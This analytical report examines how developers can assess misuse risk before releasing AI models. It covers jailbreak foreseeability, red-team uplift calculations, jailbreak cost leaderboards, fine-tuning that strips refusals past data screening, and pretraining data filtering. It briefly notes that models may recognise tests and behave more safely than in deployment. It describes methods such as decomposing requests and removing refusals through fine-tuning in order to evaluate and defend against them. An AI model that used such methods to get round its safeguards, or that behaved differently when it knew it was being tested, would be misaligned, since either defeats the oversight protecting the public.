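| Incentive from the release | Help that the model would otherwise refuse | A model that no longer refuses | Depends on what the state already has |

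Misuse is most clearly foreseeable when a jailbreak has already been posted. If a working jailbreak for Model V is on a public forum on the day of release, the developer has to assume that people will use it. If somebody posts one a week later, the developer couldn't have predicted the wording, but it could have predicted that some jailbreak would appear, as Anthropic does for its own models. An assessment that relies on nobody finding a jailbreak therefore ignores a foreseeable misuse, even if none was public when the developer wrote it. This evidence can't show whether the jailbreak matters, since it may unlock nothing that attackers can't already get elsewhere.

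Fine-tuning that removes refusals is almost as clearly foreseeable. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than 20 US cents. With open weights, one competent person can do the work and share the result with everyone else. Many people would want such a model just because refusals annoy them. A developer that releases the weights of Model V should expect copies without refusals to circulate.

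Fine-tuning that teaches Model V new ways to attack is a harder case. It requires good examples of attacks, which are hard to collect, and someone who can tell whether the training has worked. Fewer people have that skill, and those who do may need the model less. A developer could reasonably assess a moderate amount of such training and report the limit it chose, but the five kinds of evidence can't be used to set that limit.

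The evidence conflicts on whether an attack by a state is foreseeable, because the developer can foresee the attacker and the motive but not the method. An intelligence service might spend a year and several million dollars finding a secret way past Model V's classifier or stealing its weights. The cost and the small number of possible attackers make this less predictable than a jailbreak posted on a forum. But governments already invest heavily in hacking, so it would be odd to call their interest in a strong hacking model unforeseeable.

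The definitions don't resolve this conflict. An attack that took a year of secret work is hardly "readily predictable" in the sense of Guide 51, though it might be reasonably foreseeable in the sense of the AI Act. A developer might also argue that a state with its own advanced models would gain little from Model V. Somebody would have to check this argument about added risk against the state's actual capabilities, which outsiders may not know. An assessment is most useful when it states which attackers it assumes the safeguards can withstand, so that readers don't mistake resistance to amateurs for resistance to an intelligence service.

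There is also no agreed probability above which a misuse counts as foreseeable. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so it makes sense to examine an unlikely attack that could kill thousands before a common one that causes embarrassment. But this definition doesn't determine how unlikely a misuse must be before a developer can ignore it. Two assessors could agree that a state's attempt at misuse has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding and still disagree about whether the assessment has to cover it.

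Whether misuse counts as foreseeable also depends on how precisely it is described. A developer can easily foresee that somebody will use Model V for extortion, but cannot foresee that a particular gang will use a particular prompt against a particular hospital. A developer that wants to avoid responsibility will therefore prefer the detailed description, while a plaintiff will prefer the general one. For a release assessment, a sensible description is specific enough for the developer to act on, such as by choosing a test or a safeguard. For example, "criminals will split an attack on a hospital into harmless-looking requests" is specific enough to test without identifying the hospital.

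## Whether resistance to jailbreaks can be shown before release

An assessment can state which attackers a model's safeguards should withstand, but it also needs evidence that they do. For a model behind an interface, most of this evidence comes from red teams, and it is hard to interpret. For example, a developer whose testers took nine days to find a jailbreak doesn't yet know whether that is enough resistance against the attackers named in the assessment.

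*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* offers one way to assess resistance to jailbreaks before release. Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research wrote it in 2025 with five colleagues, three of whom worked at AISI. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one of several approaches, since a developer might instead argue that the model can't do the harmful task at all, or that society can withstand the misuse.

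### From hours of jailbreaking to expected harm

The assistant in the example would be dangerous without safeguards, so its developer can't use an inability argument. The top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, which the developer might measure in deaths or money per year. The case covers novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Novices are people with little or no relevant experience and a budget of less than $30,000.

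Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need to ask. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them. Testers may reword the requests, break them into parts, start with the easiest, and use anything a novice could use, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). This produces a curve for each tester showing how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours.

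If the developer banned testers' accounts, the testers would spend less of their time looking for jailbreaks. Instead, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds to their total the time they would have needed to get a new account. Another red team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

The test also has to account for patching. The example developer retrains the model and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get every request answered before the next patch, but a real novice can probably use only a few answers a day. The developer therefore also patches after every three successful requests during the test.

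The results are conservative only if the testers are better at jailbreaking than the novices they stand in for, and want to succeed. The example developer hires people for their record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums when they succeed, and drops contractors who do much worse than the rest. It also makes sure that no tester owns shares in the company, since a shareholder would gain from failing to find a jailbreak.

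### The uplift model with numbers

The uplift model turns the red team's curves into expected harm. Risk per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the probability that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. The uplift is the difference between the risk with the guarded model available and the risk with no model:

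U = R_post − R_none

Experts estimate a, D, f(t) and p_none(t), the success curve for people without the model. They use capability tests to estimate p_pre(t), the curve for people who have the model without its safeguards. (The paper prints p_pre in its formula for R_none, which must be a misprint, because its own definitions call for p_none.) The curve for the guarded model comes from the red team's results:

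p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number of requests a novice makes per week with the unguarded model, and E(r) is the total time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. In other words, a novice who gets the same answers makes the same progress, but needs extra time to jailbreak the model.

Suppose the developer of Model V, the flaw-finding model, wants to release it behind the guarded interface, and the harm being assessed is novices extorting money from small hospitals. All the figures here are illustrative except the two-week minimum, which comes from the example safety case. Novices make 100 attempts a year, each success does $2 million of damage, and the developer's threshold is $5 million of added damage a year. With the unguarded model, a novice makes ten requests a week, or one every half a working day. The red team finds that getting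 each request past the safeguards takes another full day. The work therefore takes three times as long, so a novice gets as much done in twelve weeks with the guarded model as in four with the unguarded one.

| Time the novice will spend | Share of attempts | Success without Model V | Success with unguarded Model V | Success with guarded Model V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
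| 12 weeks | 30% | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| 24 weeks | 10% | 4% | 40% | 12% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.7% | 13% | 2.7% |
| Expected damage per year | | $1.4 million | $26 million | $5.4 million |

Four weeks with the guarded model are equivalent to less than a week and a half with the unguarded one. That is below the two-week minimum, so nobody in the first row succeeds. Twenty-four weeks with the guarded model are equivalent to eight with the unguarded one, and the example assumes that 12 per cent of novices would succeed after those eight weeks.

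The uplift is $5.4 million minus $1.4 million, or $4 million a year. This is below the threshold, so the developer can release the model. Without safeguards the uplift would be $24.6 million, almost five times the threshold.

### How easily the answer changes

The result depends heavily on the red team's estimate. If real attackers need only half a day to get each request past the safeguards, the work takes twice as long instead of three times as long. Assuming the unguarded model gives a 1 per cent chance of success after two weeks and 8 per cent after six, the uplift rises to $8.6 million, and the release clearly fails.

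The danger also depends on whether attackers have to work out how to evade the safeguards once or every time. If somebody develops a universal jailbreak in a day and it keeps working, E(r) stays at one day however many requests follow, and the guarded model is almost as dangerous as the unguarded one. Daily patching and account bans help because they force the attacker to repeat the effort.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* lists six assumptions behind the model and says that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. If the release of Model V encouraged 200 novices to try instead of 100, the damage with Model V would be $10.8 million, while the damage without it would still be $1.4 million. The uplift would be $9.4 million, even if the safeguards performed exactly as the red team predicted.

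Another assumption is that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded model. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, point out that realistic attackers can ask for help with small, harmless-looking tasks across many independent queries. The example red team may also break requests into parts, so a skilled one could detect some of these attacks. A search for universal jailbreaks would miss them, because the attacker doesn't need one.

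The case also requires the model to behave the same way in tests as it does after release. The paper treats deliberate faking as unlikely, partly because models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That reason may be getting weaker. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. A model that recognises a red team might refuse its requests more firmly than it would refuse a criminal's.

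Model V is a poor fit for this kind of case. The developer has to show that the model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one route to harm, but skilled hackers would probably find Model V useful too. The paper also acknowledges that its argument is hard to make when a small number of requests can cause significant harm, and it leaves open how to handle harms that happen too fast for the developer to respond. If one exploit from Model V lets a criminal into a hospital's network in an afternoon, the two-week minimum and the table are both wrong. The method is better suited to slow projects, such as growing a pathogen.

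### What happens after release

Many more people look for jailbreaks after release than before, and most mean no harm but may share what they find. The example developer therefore keeps its red team working, perhaps through a bounty programme like Anthropic's. It has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold.

The paper calls the month arbitrary. In its simulation, which uses example figures, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. The risk rises gradually because novices need a long time to finish their attempts. It crosses the threshold three months later, so a month would be soon enough in that case.

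A month might be too long a response time for Model V. If the risk jumped to the unguarded level immediately, eleven normal months and one month at that level would add about $5.7 million of expected damage over the year, which is above the threshold. If the response took a week, the total would be only about $4.4 million. The estimate is pessimistic, since attempts take time, but it shows that a claim about the strength of safeguards is incomplete without a response time.

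The evidence for the response time is the weakest in the example. The claim that the developer will act within a month rests on the developer's own policies. A footnote suggests that developers should practise their response before release. A developer could include records of such drills in an assessment, and they would be much better evidence than a promise.

### What a failed search proves

Suppose a red team searches for H hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and that such searches succeed at random at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability of finding nothing is e^(−λH), which falls below 5 per cent once λH exceeds about 3. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/H, or equivalently that finding a universal jailbreak takes more than H/3 hours on average. For example, 3,000 hours of unsuccessful searching would support a claim that finding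 one takes at least 1,000 hours on average.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also applies to separate attempts, where n independent failures imply that fewer than about 3 in n such attempts would succeed. Multiplying by the cost of an hour or an attempt converts the bound to money.

This bound applies to the average effort one person needs to find a jailbreak. Thousands of users may search after release, so a developer could honestly report a high bound and still expect someone to find a jailbreak in the first week.

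The bound also holds only for attackers like the testers, because the calculation treats every later attempt as another draw from the same pool. The failed search is no evidence about techniques that no tester tried. Another thousand hours from the same team would raise the bound without fixing this. Testers with different skills might lower it considerably, which would be more useful to know. A case study that AISI published in November 2026 found a similar problem in tests of monitors, where the choice of attacks can make the results misleading.

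iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan. Testers who stop early may therefore overestimate how well a model would resist a persistent attacker.

### FAR.AI's prices

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) is the most systematic comparison so far. The team tried 1,500 attacks on four leading models that users can reach only through their developers' servers. Of these attacks, 1,000 were random combinations of 67 known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The team used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in a domain. To save money, they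 first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and continued only with promising attacks.

The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, so more than three-quarters of them worked on Grok in at least one domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives totals of 448 for Grok and 249 for Gemini. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

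Timm and colleagues also estimated how much an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak by trying random attacks. The attacker would run a cheap test on each attack, then confirm the promising ones.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
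| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

These prices depend on the attacker as well as the model. An attacker who skips the cheap test and checks every attack in full would pay about $6,200 for a cyber jailbreak of Gemini instead of $581. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also gives a third figure, FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, which puts a cyber jailbreak of Grok at $24 instead of $206. The ranking of the models stays the same, but a developer that quotes a price in an assessment has to explain how it assumes the attacker searches.

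The $14,200 figure comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would need more than 333 tries on average. Timm and colleagues say they are 95 per cent confident that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much, which is too strong, because an attacker can be lucky. If exactly 3 attacks in 1,000 worked, about a quarter of attackers would find one in their first 100 tries, for less than a third of the average cost. The bound also depends on FAR.AI's own budget, because a failed search ten times as long would have raised it roughly tenfold without any change to the safeguards.

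The lower bound of $14,200 doesn't show that a novice couldn't afford a jailbreak, since the novice in the example safety case may have up to $30,000. However, the true cost could be far higher than the bound, and the novice would still need FAR.AI's tools or something like them.

The biology results are weaker evidence than they look, because some of the blanks in that column may be grading errors. When the team compared the automated graders' verdicts with human labels on 600 responses, the graders had missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes overall and a third of those in biology. A jailbreak that worked on every biological request might therefore score only about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent bar. Ten jailbreaks of the older Grok 4.3 did clear the bar in biology, so the graders can't have missed a third of the successes every time.

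The more important gap is in the choice of attacks. The team left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. It also tested the models only in ordinary chats, not in long tasks with tools. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before launch, in some cases within hours. These jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as finding flaws and writing exploits. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated AISI's reported attacks, which may explain part of the difference between AISI's results and FAR.AI's. But anyone who had read only FAR.AI's result would have overestimated the model's resistance to jailbreaks.

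Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak from FAR.AI's set reliably produces usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI says a model can meet this standard and still be insecure. Failing is more informative, because it means people can break the model with techniques that other companies already defend against.

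This is a sensible minimum for a release assessment. A developer could run the test before release and would find it hard to explain away a failure. But the leaderboard can't replace the uplift model. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker, and the price of one jailbreak doesn't show how long it will keep working or how soon somebody will notice it.

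### What AISI's testers found

AISI has tested more systems than FAR.AI has, using experts who can adapt as they go. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and that the answers these jailbreaks produce are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The effort needed to jailbreak leading systems has increased, however. AISI tested whether two such systems, released six months apart, could be made to help with biological misuse. Its experts jailbroke the earlier one in ten minutes with a publicly known technique, but needed over seven hours and a new jailbreak for the later one. The UK government describes this as part of "huge strides" in safeguards.

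The fortyfold increase is real progress, but seven hours is about one working day. In the Model V example, a lasting jailbreak that takes a day to develop leaves almost all of the risk that would exist without safeguards. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did, and a patch might force the novice to start again. Without measurements of novice time and the effect of patches, a reader can't tell whether the increase in expert time makes a large difference to the risk or hardly any.

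Biology is also one of the best-defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies leads much of this work at AISI and co-wrote the example safety case. The gap between these figures means that a developer can't use a good result on pathogens to support a claim about hacking, and would need to test Model V separately on cyber requests.

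More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness across models in a public competition. It thinks a company's effort on defences matters much more. Robustness can even decline between versions. According to Mowshowitz's account of *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI observed that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted what they refuse. An assessment of the previous version would have missed the decline.

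AISI has published little about the strength of misuse safeguards since then. The main exception is a February 2026 post introducing an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It is one of the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out. If such attacks become cheap to run, the hours that human experts need to find a jailbreak will be a less reliable measure of the time and money an attacker needs.

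### A price instead of immunity

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* assumes that every frontier model can be broken at some price, and AISI's results so far support this. If this is right, assessors cannot honestly claim that a model is immune to jailbreaks, but they can claim that a jailbreak would cost a given type of attacker at least a stated amount, that monitoring will detect a stated share of misuse, and that the developer will respond within a stated time.

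The value of monitoring depends on how many requests the attacker needs to make. Suppose it catches one jailbroken request in twenty, independently. A novice who needs 40 requests then has a 13 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed, while one who needs only five has a 77 per cent chance. In practice, detections won't be independent, because phrasing that gets past a classifier once will probably do so again. A developer should therefore measure detection over whole projects as well as single requests.

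Several organisations accept claims of this kind. The example safety case requires only that expected harm stay below a threshold. AISI says safeguards won't prevent all misuse but can delay it, giving defenders an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare. Anthropic has said full resistance is probably impossible, and AlgorithmWatch would excuse providers whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a weaker kind of claim, because a model can be much more robust than its predecessor and still be easy to jailbreak.

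Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has become more hopeful about defences. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes him as fairly pessimistic until recently. But FAR.AI still treats its standard as a minimum, and wants developers to have several layers of safeguards so that one can fail without disaster.

The US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release because of a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. A government that acts on a single jailbreak without considering how much harm it makes possible is applying a stricter test than any developer can reliably pass.

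For the gravest harms, there is a better reason to doubt that measuring how hard a model is to jailbreak is enough. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues limit the chance of a mass-casualty event to one in ten million per year. By the rule of three, showing that the chance is that low through jailbreak tests alone would take about 30 million independent failed attempts. A developer would have to base most of the case on other estimates, such as how few people attempt mass murder and how often they fail in the laboratory. Red teams can't measure either of these, so the assessment would depend mainly on the judgement of experts on weapons and terrorism.

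## Whether an assessment can cover fine-tuning and released weights

The effort a jailbreak takes matters most when the attacker has to repeat it because the developer patches the model or closes the account. Fine-tuning can permanently remove a model's refusals, and the developer cannot detect or undo this on downloaded weights. An assessment that covers fine-tuning has to establish what the altered model can do, or how hard the model is to alter.

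### Fine-tuning through a company's own service

In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed an OpenAI model's safeguards for less than 20 cents. That experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because companies have since started screening the examples that customers upload. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the screening works by attacking models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic allowed customers to fine-tune, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's service and the Amazon service that offered Claude screened the training data, while Google's didn't.

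The team got its data past the screening and then put 60 harmful requests to each fine-tuned model. An automated grader scored the answers from 0 (useless) to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The most effective kind of attack produced scores close to 1. For comparison, the team also tried several strong jailbreaks without fine-tuning, which all scored below 0.6. A fine-tuning job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

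Three of the four OpenAI models that Murphy and colleagues checked also stayed capable, doing about as well on a broad test of academic knowledge after the attack as before it. By contrast, they say, jailbreaks that make a model more willing to help usually make its answers worse. AISI's experts have found universal jailbreaks that avoid this drawback, though finding one for a well-defended model took them hours.

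The grader didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the study shows that the models would help with almost anything, but not how useful their help was. The models are also old, so the study is weak evidence about how well companies screen training data in late 2026. A developer can run a classifier on the altered model's answers as well as on the training data, which might stop many harmful answers.

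Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any model that people can fine-tune also releases its "evil twin", which is just as capable and can be used for any purpose. They want developers to make a formal case that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed. Assuming that every safeguard fails is right for open weights but somewhat too pessimistic for a fine-tuning service, where the developer can still read the logs and delete the altered model. A developer who wants credit for those measures has to test them against people who are allowed to use the service.

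This could change the decision in the earlier calculation for Model V, the flaw-finding model. The guarded interface passed because its added damage was $4 million a year, below the $5 million threshold. Suppose a $50 fine-tuning job removes the refusals, and the remaining classifier delays each request by half a day instead of a full day. The added damage would then rise to $8.6 million a year, so the developer could offer the guarded interface but not the fine-tuning service.

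### The inability argument after fine-tuning

If one assumes that the safeguards fail, the most direct way to argue that a release is safe is to show that the model can't do the harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out this inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which it can list, and novel ones, which it can't.
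2. For the conventional ones, it describes who attacks what and how, starting with the cases that demand the least skill. In the main example, a technical non-expert looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure and exploits them.
3. It chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a prepared system and find a hidden piece of text.
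4. It finds out how people of different skill levels do on these tasks. The model passes if it doesn't raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
5. It shows that the testers got the most out of the model, using good prompts, extra tools and, where the attacker in question is sophisticated, fine-tuning.

The second step assumes that a model that can't carry out the easiest attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. Such reasoning is plausible for people but less so for AI models, which can fail at simple tasks and do well at some difficult ones.

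In this template, assessors fine-tune the model to measure it. To cover fine-tuning as a form of misuse, the developer has to broaden the claim from "this model can't do it" to "no version that a given attacker could make from this model can do it". The assessor's fine-tuned version can fairly stand in for the attacker's version only if the assessor's training data, skill and computing power at least match the attacker's.

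Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true. A state might have a private collection of software vulnerabilities to train on, and people who find better ways to improve a model don't always publish them. Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out an ability the model has. They propose setting the danger threshold low enough that some improvement after the test wouldn't matter. That is sensible, but the developer then has to justify the size of the margin.

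Novel attacks are a bigger problem for open weights. Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on them to monitor for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case when they find one, and have an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer do most of this, and revising the safety case won't change the copies people have already downloaded. Goemans and colleagues recognise the difficulty and suggest that an open release may need more foresight and more comprehensive risk modelling, but they don't explain how foresight could replace the missing controls.

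Model V can't pass this test in any release mode, but its developer might still use an inability argument for other harms. A model trained mostly on source code probably can't help anyone grow a pathogen, and the assessor could check this by fine-tuning the model on biology. If the model is released through the fine-tuning service, the assessor needs to try only the kinds and amounts of training that the service permits. If the weights are open, the limit is whatever an attacker can afford, so testing the same claim is much more expensive.

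### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI did this for the larger model in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They object that developers of other recent open models estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refuses unsafe requests, although a determined attacker wouldn't use that version.

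OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who can't train a comparable model from scratch. It simulated this attacker using its own best training methods. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until the model refused almost none of them. The model still did as well as before on general science questions. OpenAI then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with access to a web browser, and the other at hacking.

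Wallace and colleagues measured absolute risk by comparing the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to measure marginal risk.

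| | Biology version of gpt-oss | Hacking version of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the others; similar on average in outside tests | Worse on every test where the scores differed |
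| Compared with open models | Usually the best, by small margins | No comparison |
| Compared with people | Below experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Zero on all five simulated networks without hints, where a professional would probably succeed |

The hacking version failed mostly because of general weaknesses that more hacking data doesn't fix, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version had reached the High level, and the company released the weights.

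The comparison with other open models probably exaggerated the marginal risk of gpt-oss. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival models for harm, because it lacked the capacity to do this for all of them, and it ran most of them without a browser. Their worst-case capabilities were therefore probably higher than their scores suggest, which makes the finding of a small marginal risk more credible. The finding also depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through the assessment. It says gpt-oss no longer stood out in biology because of the advances in those two models.

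### What the outside reviewers could not check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations (METR 2025). A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. OpenAI asked METR to remove one reference to an early draft, and METR reports that its conclusions didn't change.

METR's main complaint is that OpenAI hasn't published the results that would put a model at the High level. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but not what they were or how it had chosen them. This matters because o3 was itself close to the High level. METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations and fell short only on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. If o3 was only just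 below the threshold, showing that another model is slightly weaker than o3 isn't very reassuring. OpenAI replied that it makes such decisions holistically, and o3 also fell short of experts on a newer troubleshooting test. But readers can't tell how far below the threshold o3 was without knowing what the threshold is.

OpenAI also limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI reports acting on 11. OpenAI says those 11 include nine of METR's 17, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. METR believes OpenAI at least partly addressed all six recommendations that METR had marked as urgent.

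The test also left out attackers and modifiers with more resources than the imagined one. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. This release matters to the assessment because someone else could then start from the improved model. It may also be easier to foresee than a terrorist with a million-dollar computing budget, because the start-up has money, good data and a legitimate reason to do the work. Whether the start-up would be legally responsible is a separate question, which EU law addresses and California's vetoed bill SB 1047 tried to settle.

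Wallace and colleagues give further reasons they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they didn't train the model on the documents about dangerous topics that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. "Worst case" therefore means the best that one well-equipped team managed in a limited time, though this is still far better evidence than a refusal rate.

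A test like this would give a clear answer about Model V's absolute risk. If the weights were open, the added damage in the earlier example would be $24.6 million a year, the figure for the unguarded model, even before anyone trained it to attack better. The altered model would stay under the $5 million threshold only if it gave novices an average chance of success of 3.2 per cent or less, and the unguarded Model V already gives them 13 per cent.

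The marginal comparison could give the opposite result. Suppose attackers can already download a rival model that, after similar fine-tuning, gives them an 11 per cent chance. They would do $22 million of damage without Model V and $26 million with it. The added damage is $4 million, so the release passes. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison alone, because small increases from successive open releases can add up.

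### Removing knowledge before the model learns it

A developer could also try to make the weights resist harmful fine-tuning. Most attempts add a safeguard after the main training, and they have done badly. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined safeguards such as TAR and SEAM, which are meant to withstand fine-tuning. Without an attack, harmful requests succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, but simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning raised this to between 16 and 97 per cent. The paper's own defence, ART, lowered the success rates, but none of the defences completely stopped the attacks, because the model still has the harmful knowledge and the safeguard only hides it.

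Filtering the training data is a more promising method, because the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some without documents related to dual-use biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was just over 8 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. The milder filter used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and restored many of them. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the harder of two versions of a test of knowledge related to biological threats.

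O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful topics. Filtering therefore also protects customers who might accidentally weaken a safeguard.

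But a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to filtering reduced this problem, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can find the text may not gain much from the model. This is a fair point if the model only helps look up facts, but a weaker one if it can combine facts from many documents into a plan.

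They also admit that 10,000 steps isn't very much, since someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for a fine-tuning run of that length costs about $50, provided the attacker already has a suitable dataset. Getting one may be harder. The public dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material.

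Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering of training data in a field where the attacker has the data that was removed. They trained protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of proteins, with up to 3 billion parameters and without any viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected them otherwise, and the effect grew with model size. But most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, so an average score could obscure families for which the filter did almost nothing. Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost $47 to $79 in the most expensive case.

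The cost of recovery rose with model size, so filtering might last longer in frontier models than in these small ones. But even 10,000 times the cost would be less than $800,000, which is within the budget OpenAI gave its imagined attacker.

The newest result is more encouraging. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) left out the unwanted text and, during the main training, also repeatedly pushed the model to get worse at predicting it. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens to match an unfiltered model on medical text as with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, the computing cost would rise from $50 to only about $1,000. Finding 20 times as much text might be the greater obstacle, unless the attacker can reuse the same text. The experiment used a model of only a billion parameters and tested medical knowledge in general, so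 it is too early to base a safety case on it.

| Safeguard | Where researchers tested it | What it withstood | What overcame it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals, with screening of training data (Murphy and colleagues) | Commercial fine-tuning services | Ordinary harmful requests | A fine-tuning job costing about $50 |
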